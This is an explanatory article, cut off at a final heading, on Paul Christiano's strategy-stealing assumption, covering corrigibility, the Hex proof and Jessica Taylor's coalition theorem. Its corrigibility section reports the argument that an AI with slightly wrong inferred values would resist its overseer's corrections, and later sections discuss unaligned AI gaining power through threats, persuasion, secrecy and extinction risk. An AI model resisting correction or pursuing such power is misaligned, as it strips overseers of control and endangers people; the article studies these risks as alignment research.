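# The strategy-stealing assumption: keeping humans in control so that they can work out their values later

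## The problem of aiming AI at values people have not worked out

The strategy-stealing assumption is an idea in AI alignment, the field that tries to make powerful AI systems act as people intend. Roughly, it holds that a group of people with AI systems working for them could gain influence over the long-run future in any way that an AI with its own aims and similar resources could. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

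The strategy-stealing assumption bears on an older problem. A powerful AI needs a goal, but people do not know what they want in the long run. They disagree about what a good society looks like and how much animals matter, and hardly anyone has a settled view on what to do with the resources of other solar systems. Any list of values written today would contain mistakes, and an AI good enough at pursuing the list would pursue the mistakes too. If the assumption holds, nobody has to finish the list first, because AI systems can keep people safe and stop them from falling behind while they continue to debate their values.

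An earlier answer was to give the AI a procedure for finding the right values instead of the values themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this indirect normativity. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). The essay begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his "volition", which is easy to work out in this case.

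Coherent extrapolated volition extends this approach to everybody at once. The AI would estimate what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had grown up further in one another's company. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky recognised that this is very different from the example of the two boxes. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and is asked what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, different versions of Fred would answer differently, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. So Yudkowsky added safeguards. The AI should require more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to block one. It should leave options open where humanity's course still depended on decisions that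 nobody had made. Early in its development, it should stop and call a programmer if the extrapolation became too chaotic.

Even with the safeguards, most of the thinking in this design happens inside the AI's model of people, so a great deal depends on how well the AI predicts what they would conclude. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, restricts the proposal to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) explained why even a small error could be serious. If an AI pursues long-term values that it has inferred from its overseer, and these differ slightly from what the overseer would conclude on reflection, the AI has a reason to resist the overseer's corrections, and the two become adversaries. Christiano thought such a mismatch quite likely, because the AI's model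 of the overseer would always be wrong somewhere.

### Alignment without a finished list of values

Christiano's own definition of alignment requires much less. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) he called an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later called this intent alignment. The definition covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples for someone, not knowing that they prefer oranges, is still aligned. An aligned AI may also misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident. Christiano chose this definition to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of figuring out which thing is right, because he expected much of the second problem to be less urgent and to need quite different techniques.

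An unaligned AI pursues aims that people did not intend. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the stock example of an AI that wants lots of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing.

Christiano admitted that the phrase "what H wants" is harder to pin down than "trying". In the comments under his 2019 post, he explained that by a person's preferences he usually means preferences-on-reflection, which are what the person would prefer after suitable deliberation rather than what they say now. This partly brings back coherent extrapolated volition, but the preferences in question concern the near term. One of Christiano's examples is an instruction to make the user money and then make sure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. To follow it well, an AI has to judge which resources are worth having and whether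 the user really is in control, and the user may be unable to judge either unaided. The AI does not have to know what the user will eventually do with the money. Christiano calls what the AI gathers in such a case flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose eventual use people can decide later.

An AI that gathers power for someone should leave that person in charge of it. Christiano called an AI corrigible if it helps people check whether they built the right system and correct it if they did not. It also keeps them informed, helps them clarify their preferences, and helps them acquire resources and keep effective control of those resources. A 2015 paper from MIRI used the word more narrowly and centred on an off-switch. Its corrigible agent shuts down when its programmers press the button, does not manipulate whether they press it, and builds only successors that behave the same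 way. Strategy stealing needs the broader sense, because an AI that only shuts down on request does not gain influence for anyone.

Christiano argued, informally as he acknowledged, that corrigibility tolerates error. An AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so it has reason to accept correction and to build successors that match those preferences more closely. He pictured a broad basin in which systems that start anywhere tend towards the bottom. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone should rely on corrigibility that an AI has merely learned from examples, because a principle that looks sound while the AI is less capable than people might produce unforeseen behaviour once it is much more capable. Yudkowsky wanted a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano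 rejected the argument because he thought corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a rule that the AI explicitly considers and might reinterpret. But he made a large concession in granting that learned corrigibility is open to the ordinary reliability failures of machine learning.

A corrigible AI must also be competitive, meaning that it achieves about as much as an unaligned AI built with the same resources. Otherwise its users fall behind while they deliberate. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, claims that earlier work had not specified any goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without loss of performance. The paper uses "corrigible" in something closer to the narrow sense, for goals that allow changes through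 designated channels, so even if the method fully succeeded, it would supply only part of what Christiano had in mind.

Christiano had worked through some intermediate designs before reaching this position. One was an approval-directed agent, which at each step takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. The overseer has to judge only the next action, not the whole future of the universe, but the agent's decisions are then only as good as the overseer's judgement. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised way to strengthen that judgement. A person answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers exactly as that person would if they could consult the same machine, and so on without end.

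### Strategy stealing in the game of Hex

The assumption's name comes from an argument about board games. In Hex, two players take turns colouring hexagonal cells on a board, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. The Danish scientist and poet Piet Hein invented the game in 1942, and the American mathematician John Nash invented it again in 1948.

Hex cannot end in a draw. Silva (2007), in *Mathematics and Games, a case study*, explains this intuitively by treating one colour on a full board as water and the other as land. Either the water flows from bank to bank or a dam stops it. One of the two players can therefore always force a win with perfect play. Nash showed that it is the first player, without analysing any specific positions.

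Suppose that the second player in Hex had a winning strategy. The first player could then colour any cell, ignore it, and pretend to be the second player, using that strategy to answer each of the opponent's moves. If the strategy ever requires the cell that the first player has already taken, the first player colours another free cell and ignores that one instead. The extra cell never hurts, because it can only help to complete the first player's chain or block the opponent's. The first player would therefore win, but so would the second player, who also has a winning strategy, and they cannot both win. So the second player has no winning strategy, and since there are no draws, the first player has one.

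The argument works only if the game is symmetrical, so that either player can use the other's plan, and extra moves are harmless. Many games fail one of these conditions. In chess, a player would sometimes rather pass than move, so an extra move can lose the game. In Go, the second player usually receives compensation points, which break the symmetry.

The proof establishes that a winning strategy exists but gives no hint of what it is. When Silva wrote, people knew explicit winning strategies only for boards of up to 7 by 7 cells, and the usual board is 11 by 11. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, also lists strategies for 8 by 8 and 9 by 9 boards when the first player opens in the centre.

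This gap reflects how hard it is, in general, to find a winning move. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, studied a family of games that includes Hex, in which players take turns to claim elements and the two players' winning sets mirror each other. They proved that finding a winning first move in such games is in general PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Researchers believe that some of those problems would take far too long to solve in practice. The result holds even for games that cannot end in a draw. Bodwin and Grossman also give a simpler example, in which a two-player game without draws gains an opening step where the first player chooses which side to play. The first player can now always win, but has to know which side wins the original game in order to choose. Finding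 a winning first move is still easy in some games in the family, because they are so symmetrical that every first move is equally good.

### What Christiano borrowed from the argument

Christiano adopted the idea that symmetry can substitute for foresight. People do not know the best way to gain influence over the next thousand years. But if their position is similar enough to that of an unaligned AI, they may not need to know in advance, because the best way, whatever it is, is open to them too.

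Christiano did not take over the Hex proof. Hex has two players who take turns and a single winner, whereas in the world many players act at the same time and end up with larger or smaller shares of influence. Nothing in his setting corresponds to the spare first move, and he derives no contradiction. In Hex, the stolen strategy is assumed only for the sake of the argument and turns out not to exist. An unaligned AI might actually have a very good plan, and people would have to find their own counterpart to it and carry it out. The Hex proof does not show which moves to play, so it offers no help with that search. In Christiano's scheme the aligned AI does the searching, which is why it has to be about as capable as its unaligned rivals.

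The word "assumption" has caused some confusion. In the comments on the 2019 post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, observed that it sounds like something Christiano believes is true, when much of the work is trying to make it true. He added that "stealing" makes some readers think of literal theft. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for use in other arguments, such as an argument that a given alignment scheme would lead to an acceptable outcome under a strategy-stealing assumption. He agreed that the research goal of making the premise true deserved a better name, but no new name has stuck.

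### How the idea developed

Christiano came to the assumption through indirect normativity. In 2012 he published a formal proposal that made a person's long, hypothetical deliberation part of the AI's objective. In 2013 he wrote an essay on why the long-run future might be good. Jessica Taylor later gave the argument a mathematical core by proving a theorem about the share that a coalition (players who choose their actions jointly) can secure in certain games. The post that named the strategy-stealing assumption appeared on 16 September 2019 and listed eleven ways the assumption might fail. In 2021 Christiano asked how people could keep the outcome of deliberation from depending on who is winning the competition for resources.

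## What the strategy-stealing assumption says and why it might hold

Christiano began his 2019 post with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. He hoped that people could then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to go to things they like. They might, because they could split into 99 groups, each with about as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, there are 100 equal competitors. Each can expect 1% of the total, so the human groups together can expect 99%. Jessica Taylor's theorem makes this reasoning precise for one class of games.

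Whether people stay in control depends heavily on their gaining influence as effectively as the AI, because a head start does not last against a rival who grows faster. An unsigned essay, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, compares two investment firms that start with $50 each. One doubles its money every year and the other triples it. After ten years, the slower firm holds less than 2% of their combined wealth. Even if it had started with 99%, it would fall behind within twelve years. But if the slower firm can do whatever the faster one does, they grow at the same rate and keep their original shares.

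The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence.

### What the wording commits Christiano to

The words "any strategy" make this a strong claim, since a single plan with no human counterpart would refute it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* suggests that only plans that increase an AI's power need a counterpart. If people accidentally give 10% of their power to an AI that wants paperclips, and it uses that power to make paperclips rather than to gain more power, they lose only a tenth of the future and have no reason to copy its plan. The problem with this restriction is that power depends on what its holder wants. Killing everyone, for example, might increase an AI's power to make paperclips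 but could never increase humanity's power.

An "analogous" strategy may look different from the original. An AI that wants paperclips looks for plans that lead to paperclips, while the human counterpart is a plan to gain resources and decide later how to use them. In the comments, Christiano explained that the assumption amounts to people being able to convert the first kind of plan into the second. This is plausible if the AI's plan begins with money, computing power and scientific knowledge, which are useful for almost anything, but less so if the plan only works for someone who wants paperclips.

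A "similarly sized" group is one with similar resources, however many people belong to it. Under the assumption, people can therefore keep their share of resources but can't win back what they have already lost. If unaligned AI held 99%, the same reasoning would leave people with 1%. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Christiano's post that he was a little confused about how the opening case would arise. He agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting one another would probably keep their 99%. But he usually worried about people deploying AI without having solved alignment, in which case he expected unaligned AI to get most of the resources. He thought the opening case fits better if people have mostly solved alignment and someone then builds an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice.

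The assumption is only that people will end up with "flexible influence," which they may or may not use well. Wei Dai noticed that people in the discussion, including Christiano and himself, sometimes used the name for the stronger claim that gaining this influence would also lead to an acceptable outcome. That claim needs more support. For instance, Wei Dai suggested that people might have to make some highly consequential decisions early, before they have thought much further. In that case, they could keep all the resources they started with and still lose much of the value of those resources by waiting.

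### The informal argument

Christiano admitted that he had no clean argument for the assumption. He thought it plausible enough to serve as a default while people looked for ways it could fail, and added that someone who found enough failures might stop treating it as a default. His reasons amount to four premises:

1. The long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are achievable and on how much weight each set of preferences has.
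2. Present choices barely change which outcomes are achievable.
3. Preferences get their weight mostly from the resources of the agents who hold them.
4. One agent can copy another's way of gaining resources and keep the proceeds.

If all four hold, an unaligned AI influences the long run mainly by gaining resources, and people can gain resources in the same way.

Christiano acknowledged that this picture, in which the outcome depends on achievable options and weights, is crude, but he expected it to become more accurate over time. If every powerful agent would prefer some other arrangement to the current one, they all have a reason to switch. Eventually they should reach an outcome that nobody can improve for themselves without making someone else worse off. Many outcomes fit that description, and the weights determine which one they reach. In the AXRP interview, he described the future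 as a compromise between paperclips and human flourishing that might be almost all paperclips if the AI systems are much more competent than people.

Wei Dai replied that this amounts to saying that coordination is easy, at least in the long run, but that it could be hard, especially on a cosmic scale. Christiano himself had mentioned that bargaining might fail. Agents who fail to agree may destroy what they are competing for, and no set of weights describes that result well. The argument is therefore strongest when rivals make deals and keep them.

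Christiano thought that present choices barely affect what is achievable, because the limits depend mostly on distant stars, which nobody can influence yet. Colonising space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but Christiano did not expect the difference to matter much. Today's decisions move the start of colonisation by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years, and fifty years is one twenty-millionth of a billion years.

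He made a large exception for extinction. Extinction would rule out nearly every future that people could want, but an AI that wanted to make paperclips might still be able to make plenty of them. An AI that does not care whether humanity survives can therefore threaten or risk extinction in ways that people cannot copy.

### A parliament with obscure rules

The link between the weight of preferences and control of resources is looser than the rest of the argument needs. Christiano wrote only that control of resources and other forms of influence is one of the main ways preferences have weight today, and he gave a counterexample. He imagined a parliament with obscure rules, where a member can make manoeuvres that favour one set of values and that the other side cannot copy.

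Suppose any member may postpone a vote on settling another planet indefinitely. Members who want the planet left empty can get their way without spending any money. Members who want to settle it may understand the tactic perfectly, but postponing the vote doesn't help them. So the two sides don't have equally good strategies, even though they have the same rights.

Christiano answered that strategy stealing may be possible only for groups. A group could keep the option of setting up a different parliament, with rules that do not favour particular values. He was unsure whether strategy stealing would be possible even then. The option is also worth little if people notice the problem only after the decisive vote, when they can no longer change the rules.

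Copying an unaligned AI's strategy looks easiest where the aim is to gain resources. In Christiano's example, an aligned AI does exactly what an unaligned AI would do, except that the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account. He thought the same was true of most ways of gathering resources.

Some opportunities, such as the best site for a data centre, can go to only one competitor, but that alone does not break the symmetry. If 99 human groups and one AI bid for the site on equal terms, each has a 1% chance of getting it, so the human groups together have a 99% chance. The symmetry fails if the AI can bid earlier, knows something the human groups do not, or will do things they refuse to do.

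Secrecy and lack of skill can also make a strategy hard to copy. In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a hedge fund with a million dollars accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. It could split the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of the competitor's size and have each invest as the competitor does. But the competitor may hide its methods, or make its profits with a machine-learning model that the nine funds lack the engineers to build. They could still copy the model if they had the competitor's source code and data. Otherwise, they would need enough skill to find something equally profitable themselves.

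### Why a majority can copy a minority

Some plans work by giving influence to other people. For instance, people might prefer to collaborate with others who share their values, so that money and power stay within the group. Christiano thought he could copy such a plan as long as his own values were as common as those of the person he was copying. A majority can therefore steal a minority's strategies, but not the reverse.

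Suppose ten of a town's 1,000 traders deal only with one another. Any ten of the other 990 can do the same. But if the 990 refuse to deal with the ten, the ten have no comparable reply, because hardly anyone would notice their boycott.

So people may not count as a majority even if they hold 99% of resources, because they may not share the same values. If humanity is divided into hundreds of small camps while all copies of an unaligned AI have the same goals, the AI may have more like-minded partners than a member of any one camp. Under Christiano's rule, the AI would then have the advantage on plans of this kind, unless the camps can cooperate.

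### An equally good strategy need not be an imitation

The assumption concerns the options that people had from the start, although the word "stealing" suggests that they watch what the AI does and then copy it. It can therefore be true even where copying would be a terrible policy. Copying would often be a bad idea because it causes delay. A company that waits to see a rival's product before designing its own will reach the market late, even if it could have designed the same product at the same time.

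When Wei Dai asked about plans that an aligned AI could not observe or understand, Christiano explained that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan, rather than watching the unaligned AI and copying it. Wei Dai proposed the name "strategy matching", which describes the idea better. But he still doubted that an AI serving people's near-term preferences could use the same procedure as an AI planning for its own long-term goal.

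*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* takes the copying more literally. It argues that people must understand an AI's strategies before they can steal them, so interpretability research (the study of how AI systems work internally) is a way to find strategies to steal. But the essay comes closer to Christiano's view when it considers a plan to kill all humans. People cannot use that plan, but they might be able to use the kind of thinking that produced it.

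People also have to choose the good strategy once it is available. Christiano wrote in the comments that he was particularly concerned that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This could happen even after researchers had learned how to align AI, because plenty of people might not bother to do it. He thought this failure probably belonged in his post, though it is not among the eleven he listed.

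### A lower target for AI design

If the assumption would hold in a world without advanced AI, the people who build AI mainly have to keep AI from making it false. Christiano wrote that "we just want to ensure that AI is compatible with strategy-stealing." That is, AI should not make it easier to gain influence for some aims than for others. Suppose that every sufficiently smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one would then help only people who wanted paperclips. To be compatible with strategy-stealing, AI must be as useful to people who want to keep their options open as it is to someone with a fixed goal.

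This is a much less ambitious goal than Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and Christiano called it an important part of why he thought people could solve alignment.

An AI could also meet the lowered target without solving many of the dangers that come later. In the AXRP interview, Christiano said he expected change to accelerate until the world looked very different every few years, and then every few months, with people understanding little of what was going on. He said things would turn out well only if some AI systems were looking out for human interests during that transition. He thought many of the later risks, such as a future nuclear war, would in a sense be problems for the civilisation that humanity becomes, which AI systems would largely run.

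The performance target, however, is high. If an aligned AI gains resources even slightly more slowly than its unaligned rivals, its users will lose a growing part of their share, as in the example of the two firms. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* concludes that if aligned AI is about as profitable as unaligned AI, most people will choose it, because they do not want humanity to go extinct. The few who choose unaligned AI will have only limited influence. The essay compares this with making it cheap to avoid emitting greenhouse gases, which reduces the need for climate policy.

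The comparison assumes that buyers can tell the two kinds of AI apart. The same essay says that losing power to an unaligned AI is like investing in a Ponzi scheme, and people who invest in one think it is sound. Buyers could make the same mistake with an unaligned AI even if an aligned one were equally profitable.

### Christiano's verdict

Christiano concluded that strategy stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation for people to act as if it were, and then to consider separately the risk from each way it could fail. Most readers who answered a poll attached to the post disagreed. Their 23 estimates of how likely the assumption is to be a good enough approximation in this sense ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and 18 were below 50%. The respondents were a small, self-selected group, so their answers cannot settle the question.

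He was also optimistic because he thought that, in practice, a large coalition of humans can do more than copy an AI's strategy, since a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. If an unaligned AI with 1% of resources plans to release a plague, people can shut it down and don't need an equivalent plan of their own. In such cases the assumption understates how well people are placed. But they have to be the majority, discover the plan in time, and agree on what to do about it.

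Christiano's list of eleven failures is easier to follow when each is matched to the part of the argument it threatens, as Lukas Finnveden did for nine of them in a comment on the post. Some failures arise because certain aims make it easier to gather influence. For instance, people may find it easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and simple goals may be easier to coordinate around. Threats and recklessness cause trouble because the competitors are not just dividing a fixed total, so one of them can gain by endangering all of it. People are also at a disadvantage because, besides influence, they want to stay alive, keep talking to one another and enjoy the present.

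Finnveden left out value drift over generations and the possibility that civilisations like ours exist inside simulations. Christiano thought humanity would have most of its impact by eventually colonising space, but that influencing the results of such simulations might also be an important part of what people do. This could change the best strategies in strange ways, though he saw no particular reason why it would stop people from matching an AI's strategy. He also doubted that simulations would account for much of humanity's influence.

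Christiano's judgements of the eleven failures in 2019 were as follows.

| Failure | What could go wrong | How serious Christiano thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI alignment | People can build smart AI but cannot make it serve their aims | The most important way the assumption is likely to fail |
| 2. Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things from earlier ones | The most obvious failure in history, but perhaps a tenth as worrying as other value drift |
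| 3. Other alignment problems | Effective institutions are easier to build for some values than for others | A real problem, but less concerning than AI alignment |
| 4. Human fragility | People need to stay alive, so an AI can threaten them | No overall rating; storing people to revive later would work but almost certainly will not be necessary |
| 5. Persuasion as fragility | An attacker changes what people want, and their AI follows | Could be a huge liability, and perhaps worse than physical fragility |
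| 6. Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to persuade people of than others | More important than fragility, because it matters before powerful AI exists |
| 7. Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority threatens destruction to get a better deal | No strong view; could be a big deal |
| 8. Recklessness | Agents who do not mind destroying the world take useful risks | Probably not a big deal, though he could easily be wrong |
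| 9. Short-term unity and coordination | AIs with explicit goals cooperate better than people do | Probably not a big problem |
| 10. Simulations | Influence over simulated civilisations changes the best strategies | Unlikely to matter much, and no obvious failure |
| 11. Other preferences | People spend resources on the present or reject ruthless methods | Mostly not a big deal, but he was not confident |

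## The coalition theorem behind the argument

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* is Christiano's source for the claim that people with 99% of resources can expect 99% of the influence. Taylor wanted to know how much a group of players can guarantee itself when nobody knows the facts that decide which plans work.

Copying a rival can help even someone who knows none of those facts. Suppose two prospectors each choose one of ten valleys. One valley contains gold, but neither prospector knows which. A prospector who goes to the right valley alone gets all the gold, and if both go there or neither does, they split it equally. If Ann knows that Bob is going to valley 4, she can guarantee herself half by going there too, without estimating where the gold is likely to be. If she goes anywhere else, she gets nothing when the gold is in valley 4.

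### Taylor's model

In Taylor's model, *n* players each choose an action from the same list without seeing the others' choices. Each player's share of some total then depends on everyone's actions and on an unknown state of the world, such as the location of the gold. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to one, so Taylor calls this a unit-sum game. An action can be as elaborate as a plan for the next thousand years, so one round of choices can represent a long competition.

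The game is symmetric if, whenever two players swap actions, they also swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same. In a symmetric game, two players who take the same action therefore get the same share.

Symmetry is easy to get wrong in a formula. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, discusses a faulty formula from a 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. If player 1 becomes player 2, player 2 becomes player 3 and player 3 becomes player 1, the new player 2 should take over player 1's action, but the formula assigns player 3's action instead. Ham proved that, with three or more players, the formula holds only if all players always get equal payoffs.

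Taylor's post contains the same formula. Taken literally, the formula would give every player exactly 1/*n* whatever anyone did, so no one would gain by forming a coalition. But her main proof only requires swapping two players at a time, and the formula is correct for those swaps. Ham also proved that a game is fully symmetric if it passes the test for every such swap.

A coalition's policy assigns a probability to each combination of actions its members might take. For example, two prospectors could toss a coin to decide who goes north and who goes south. Nobody could predict where either would go, but they would never end up in the same place. Separate coalitions make their random choices independently.

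### What a majority can sometimes win

Taylor's first theorem is that a majority can get almost everything in some games. For any number of players and any fraction above zero, she constructs a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition of more than half the players can hold the rest to at most that fraction of the total payoff in expectation.

In her game, everyone picks a number, and the players who picked the most popular number split the total equally. Suppose there are 100 players and 1,000 numbers. A coalition of 51 secretly draws a number at random, and all its members pick it. Their number always wins, and each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of picking it. The 49 outsiders together can expect less than 0.1% of the total.

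The coalition depends on good communication. If its members could not share the random number, they would have to pick separately or agree on a number beforehand. Outsiders who learned the agreed number would pick it too, and would get 49% of the total. *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) studies symmetric games where all the players but one form a coalition. It distinguishes the best the coalition can do with full communication, which Taylor's coalitions have, from the best it can do with partial communication.

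This first theorem gives no reason to think that majorities usually do so well, because Taylor designed the game to produce that result. But it rules out any useful guarantee for minorities that holds in every symmetric game, since 49 players out of 100 can end up with almost nothing however well they play. Taylor therefore asked what a majority can always secure.

### What a majority can always secure

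Christiano uses Taylor's second theorem. Let *k* be a whole number greater than one, and suppose a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game. Given the policies of everyone else, the coalition has a policy that earns it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation, whatever the state of the world. For example, two-thirds of the players can earn at least two-thirds of the total in expectation.

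The proof consists of copying the minority as many times as possible:

1. Treat everyone outside the majority as one minority with *m* members. If they belong to several coalitions, combine their policies into one. The minority contains at most 1/*k* of the players, so the majority is at least *k* − 1 times as large.
2. Divide the majority into *k* − 1 groups of *m* players each. Any players left over can do whatever they like.
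3. Have each group choose its actions at random using the minority's policy, independently of the other groups. There are now *k* groups of the same size with the same policy, counting the minority itself.
4. Let the minority and one of the other groups change places, member by member. By symmetry, they exchange shares. But both groups used the same policy, so the exchange does not alter the probability of anything. The two groups must therefore have had the same expected share to begin with. This is true in every state of the world and for every one of the groups.
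5. The *k* groups have equal expected shares, which cannot add up to more than one, because the leftover players never have negative shares. The minority therefore gets at most 1/*k*, and the majority gets everything else.

In Christiano's example, *k* is 100. If 10,000 players have equal resources and 100 of them are unaligned AI systems acting together, the 9,900 human players can form his 99 groups. Each group uses the AI systems' policy, and together the groups can expect 99% of the total.

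The theorem is about average outcomes, so people could still lose everything. If the game gave everything to one group at random, with a 1% chance of choosing the AI systems, people would still get 99% in expectation. Someone who thinks a 1% chance of losing the entire future is much worse than certainly losing 1% of it should find the theorem less reassuring.

### A game in which 60% of the players get half

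A commenter on Taylor's post suspected that her second theorem meant less than it seemed to. Subtracting 1/*n* from every player's share makes the game zero-sum, so the theorem seemed to mean only that a majority can always avoid losing. Taylor agreed that it gives a majority only a share proportional to its size and called this unsurprising. But the commenter later realised that a majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game, and a follow-up post gave examples.

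In the simplest example, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays 1, and the others split the money equally. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays.

Suppose two of the players form a coalition in which one always chooses red and the other always chooses blue. The other three also work together, but they can only all choose the same colour or split two to one.

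| Choice of the three | Final split | Net result for the three | Net result for the two | Share of the total for the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same colour | 4 to 1 | −3 | +3 | 0% |
| Two of one colour and one of the other | 3 to 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 50% |

If all three choose blue, they pay 3 between them and get nothing back. If two choose blue and one chooses red, there are three blue players and two red ones. The blue players pay 3 in total, so each red player receives 1.5. The coalition of three pays 2 and receives 1.5, for a net loss of 0.5. It cannot do any better, even if it sees the other two players' choices before choosing.

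Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by five turns the results into shares. In this version, the players with the less common colour split the whole total equally and everyone else gets nothing. The coalition of three has 60% of the players but gets at most 50% of the total. Because 60% is less than two-thirds, the theorem applies only with *k* = 2, which guarantees 50%. No better guarantee is possible for three players out of five.

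The coalition loses because one of its members has no partner. Two of the three can copy the opposing pair by choosing different colours, and each pair then gets half of the total. Whichever colour the third member chooses becomes the more common one, so that member gets nothing. Another commenter pointed out that being a majority is not itself the problem. With seven players, a coalition of four can choose two reds and two blues, and the other three lose.

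The fifth player's position also makes the coalition harder to hold together. The two members who have partners already receive everything the coalition can win, so they could keep it and abandon the third. Taylor's theorem covers only the coalition's total, so the members have to decide how to divide it.

The follow-up post extended the game to more colours, with each member of the minority choosing a different one. In that version, 199 players facing 100 make up 66.6% of the players but can guarantee themselves only half of the total. One more player would let them form a second full group of 100 and raise their guarantee to two-thirds.

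The gap is this wide only when the minority is fairly large. If unaligned AI systems made up 1.5% of the players, people could form 65 groups of the same size, with some players left over. The AI systems could expect at most 1/66, or about 1.52%. The colour game therefore does little to weaken Christiano's opening case, but it matters a good deal if people start with only 60% of resources.

### What the theorem assumes about the world

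In Taylor's model, all players have the same actions with the same results, so the majority can copy the minority. In the real world, people may not be able to copy an AI, so Christiano needs the strategy-stealing assumption to use her theorem.

Symmetry fails if the same action gains more for one player than for another because of who they are or what they want. A law allowing only humans to own land would break the symmetry in humans' favour. AI tools that work better for some aims would favour players with those aims.

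The total must also stay fixed, because the last step of the proof gives the majority everything the minority does not get, which would be wrong if some of the total could disappear. A weapon that can ruin a planet breaks this assumption. A minority could use it to make everyone else poorer without becoming any richer, and a majority that copied the minority would only add to the damage.

The majority must know the minority's policy, but it doesn't need to know what the minority actually chooses. If Bob rolls a ten-sided die to pick his valley, Ann can roll one of her own and still expect half of the gold, wherever it is. But if she doesn't know how he chooses, no policy guarantees her half. Bob might go to the right valley, and she would then get half on average only if she were certain to go there too, which she can't be for all ten valleys. An AI that kept its plans secret, or that people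 did not know existed, would violate this assumption.

Private information causes a related problem. In Taylor's model, no player's choice can depend on the unknown state of the world. But suppose Bob has a map showing where the gold is, and the gold is equally likely to be in any of the ten valleys. Over many contests, he would visit each valley about equally often. If Ann copied only those frequencies, she would find the right valley one time in ten and then have to share the gold, so she could expect 5% of it. To keep up with Bob, she needs the map or another way to get the same information.

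### Spies and different starting positions

Taylor also worried about spying. Her first theorem requires a large coalition to keep a shared random number secret from a small one. She thought this implausible, because it seems easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. If one of the 51 members leaked the number, the outsiders could all pick it.

This objection applies much less to the second theorem, because the majority does not have to coordinate as a whole. Its groups act independently, and each has to share random choices among only as many players as the minority contains. People therefore need no more coordination within each group than the AI systems have among themselves, though a hundred people may find it harder to act as one than a hundred copies of the same AI. The majority still has to learn the minority's policy before it can copy it, and a small coalition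 is difficult to spy on.

Another difficulty is that in Taylor's model, an action has the same effect whoever takes it. In the discussion of the follow-up post, a commenter proposed a simpler game that doesn't fit the model for this reason. Five people each pick a partner, and anyone who isn't in a mutual pair pays a dollar to everyone else. Nobody starts in a better position than anybody else, but the game isn't symmetric in Taylor's sense. If players 1 and 2 pick each other and player 3 also picks player 2, then players 1 and 3 have taken the same action, but only player 1 has a partner. Many ways of gaining influence in the real world, such as an alliance with a particular government, also depend on a particular partner.

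Taylor recognised that the same problem arises with ordinary ways of gathering resources, because the right action depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location. If an AI builds a solar farm on desert land it owns, a group of people in a rainy country would gain little by building the same farm at home. They might do better to copy a more general plan, such as using whatever energy source is cheapest locally. Taylor suggested treating the actions in her model as general methods like this, which turn an agent's circumstances into a strategy for gaining resources. But an observer who sees only the solar farm can describe the method behind it in many ways, and following those descriptions would lead to different actions in the rainy country. Taylor did not know how to interpret another agent's policy so that someone in a different position could copy it, and left the question for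 further work.

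## Moving reflection from the AI's objective to living people

If people can gain influence as effectively as an unaligned AI, they don't have to settle their values before they build powerful AI. But the AI that gains influence for them still needs a goal in the meantime. Christiano first tried to define such a goal in 2012, and his definition included a hypothetical person's moral reflection. By 2019 he wanted the AI to protect real people while they did the reflecting themselves.

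### A hypothetical person with an unlimited computer

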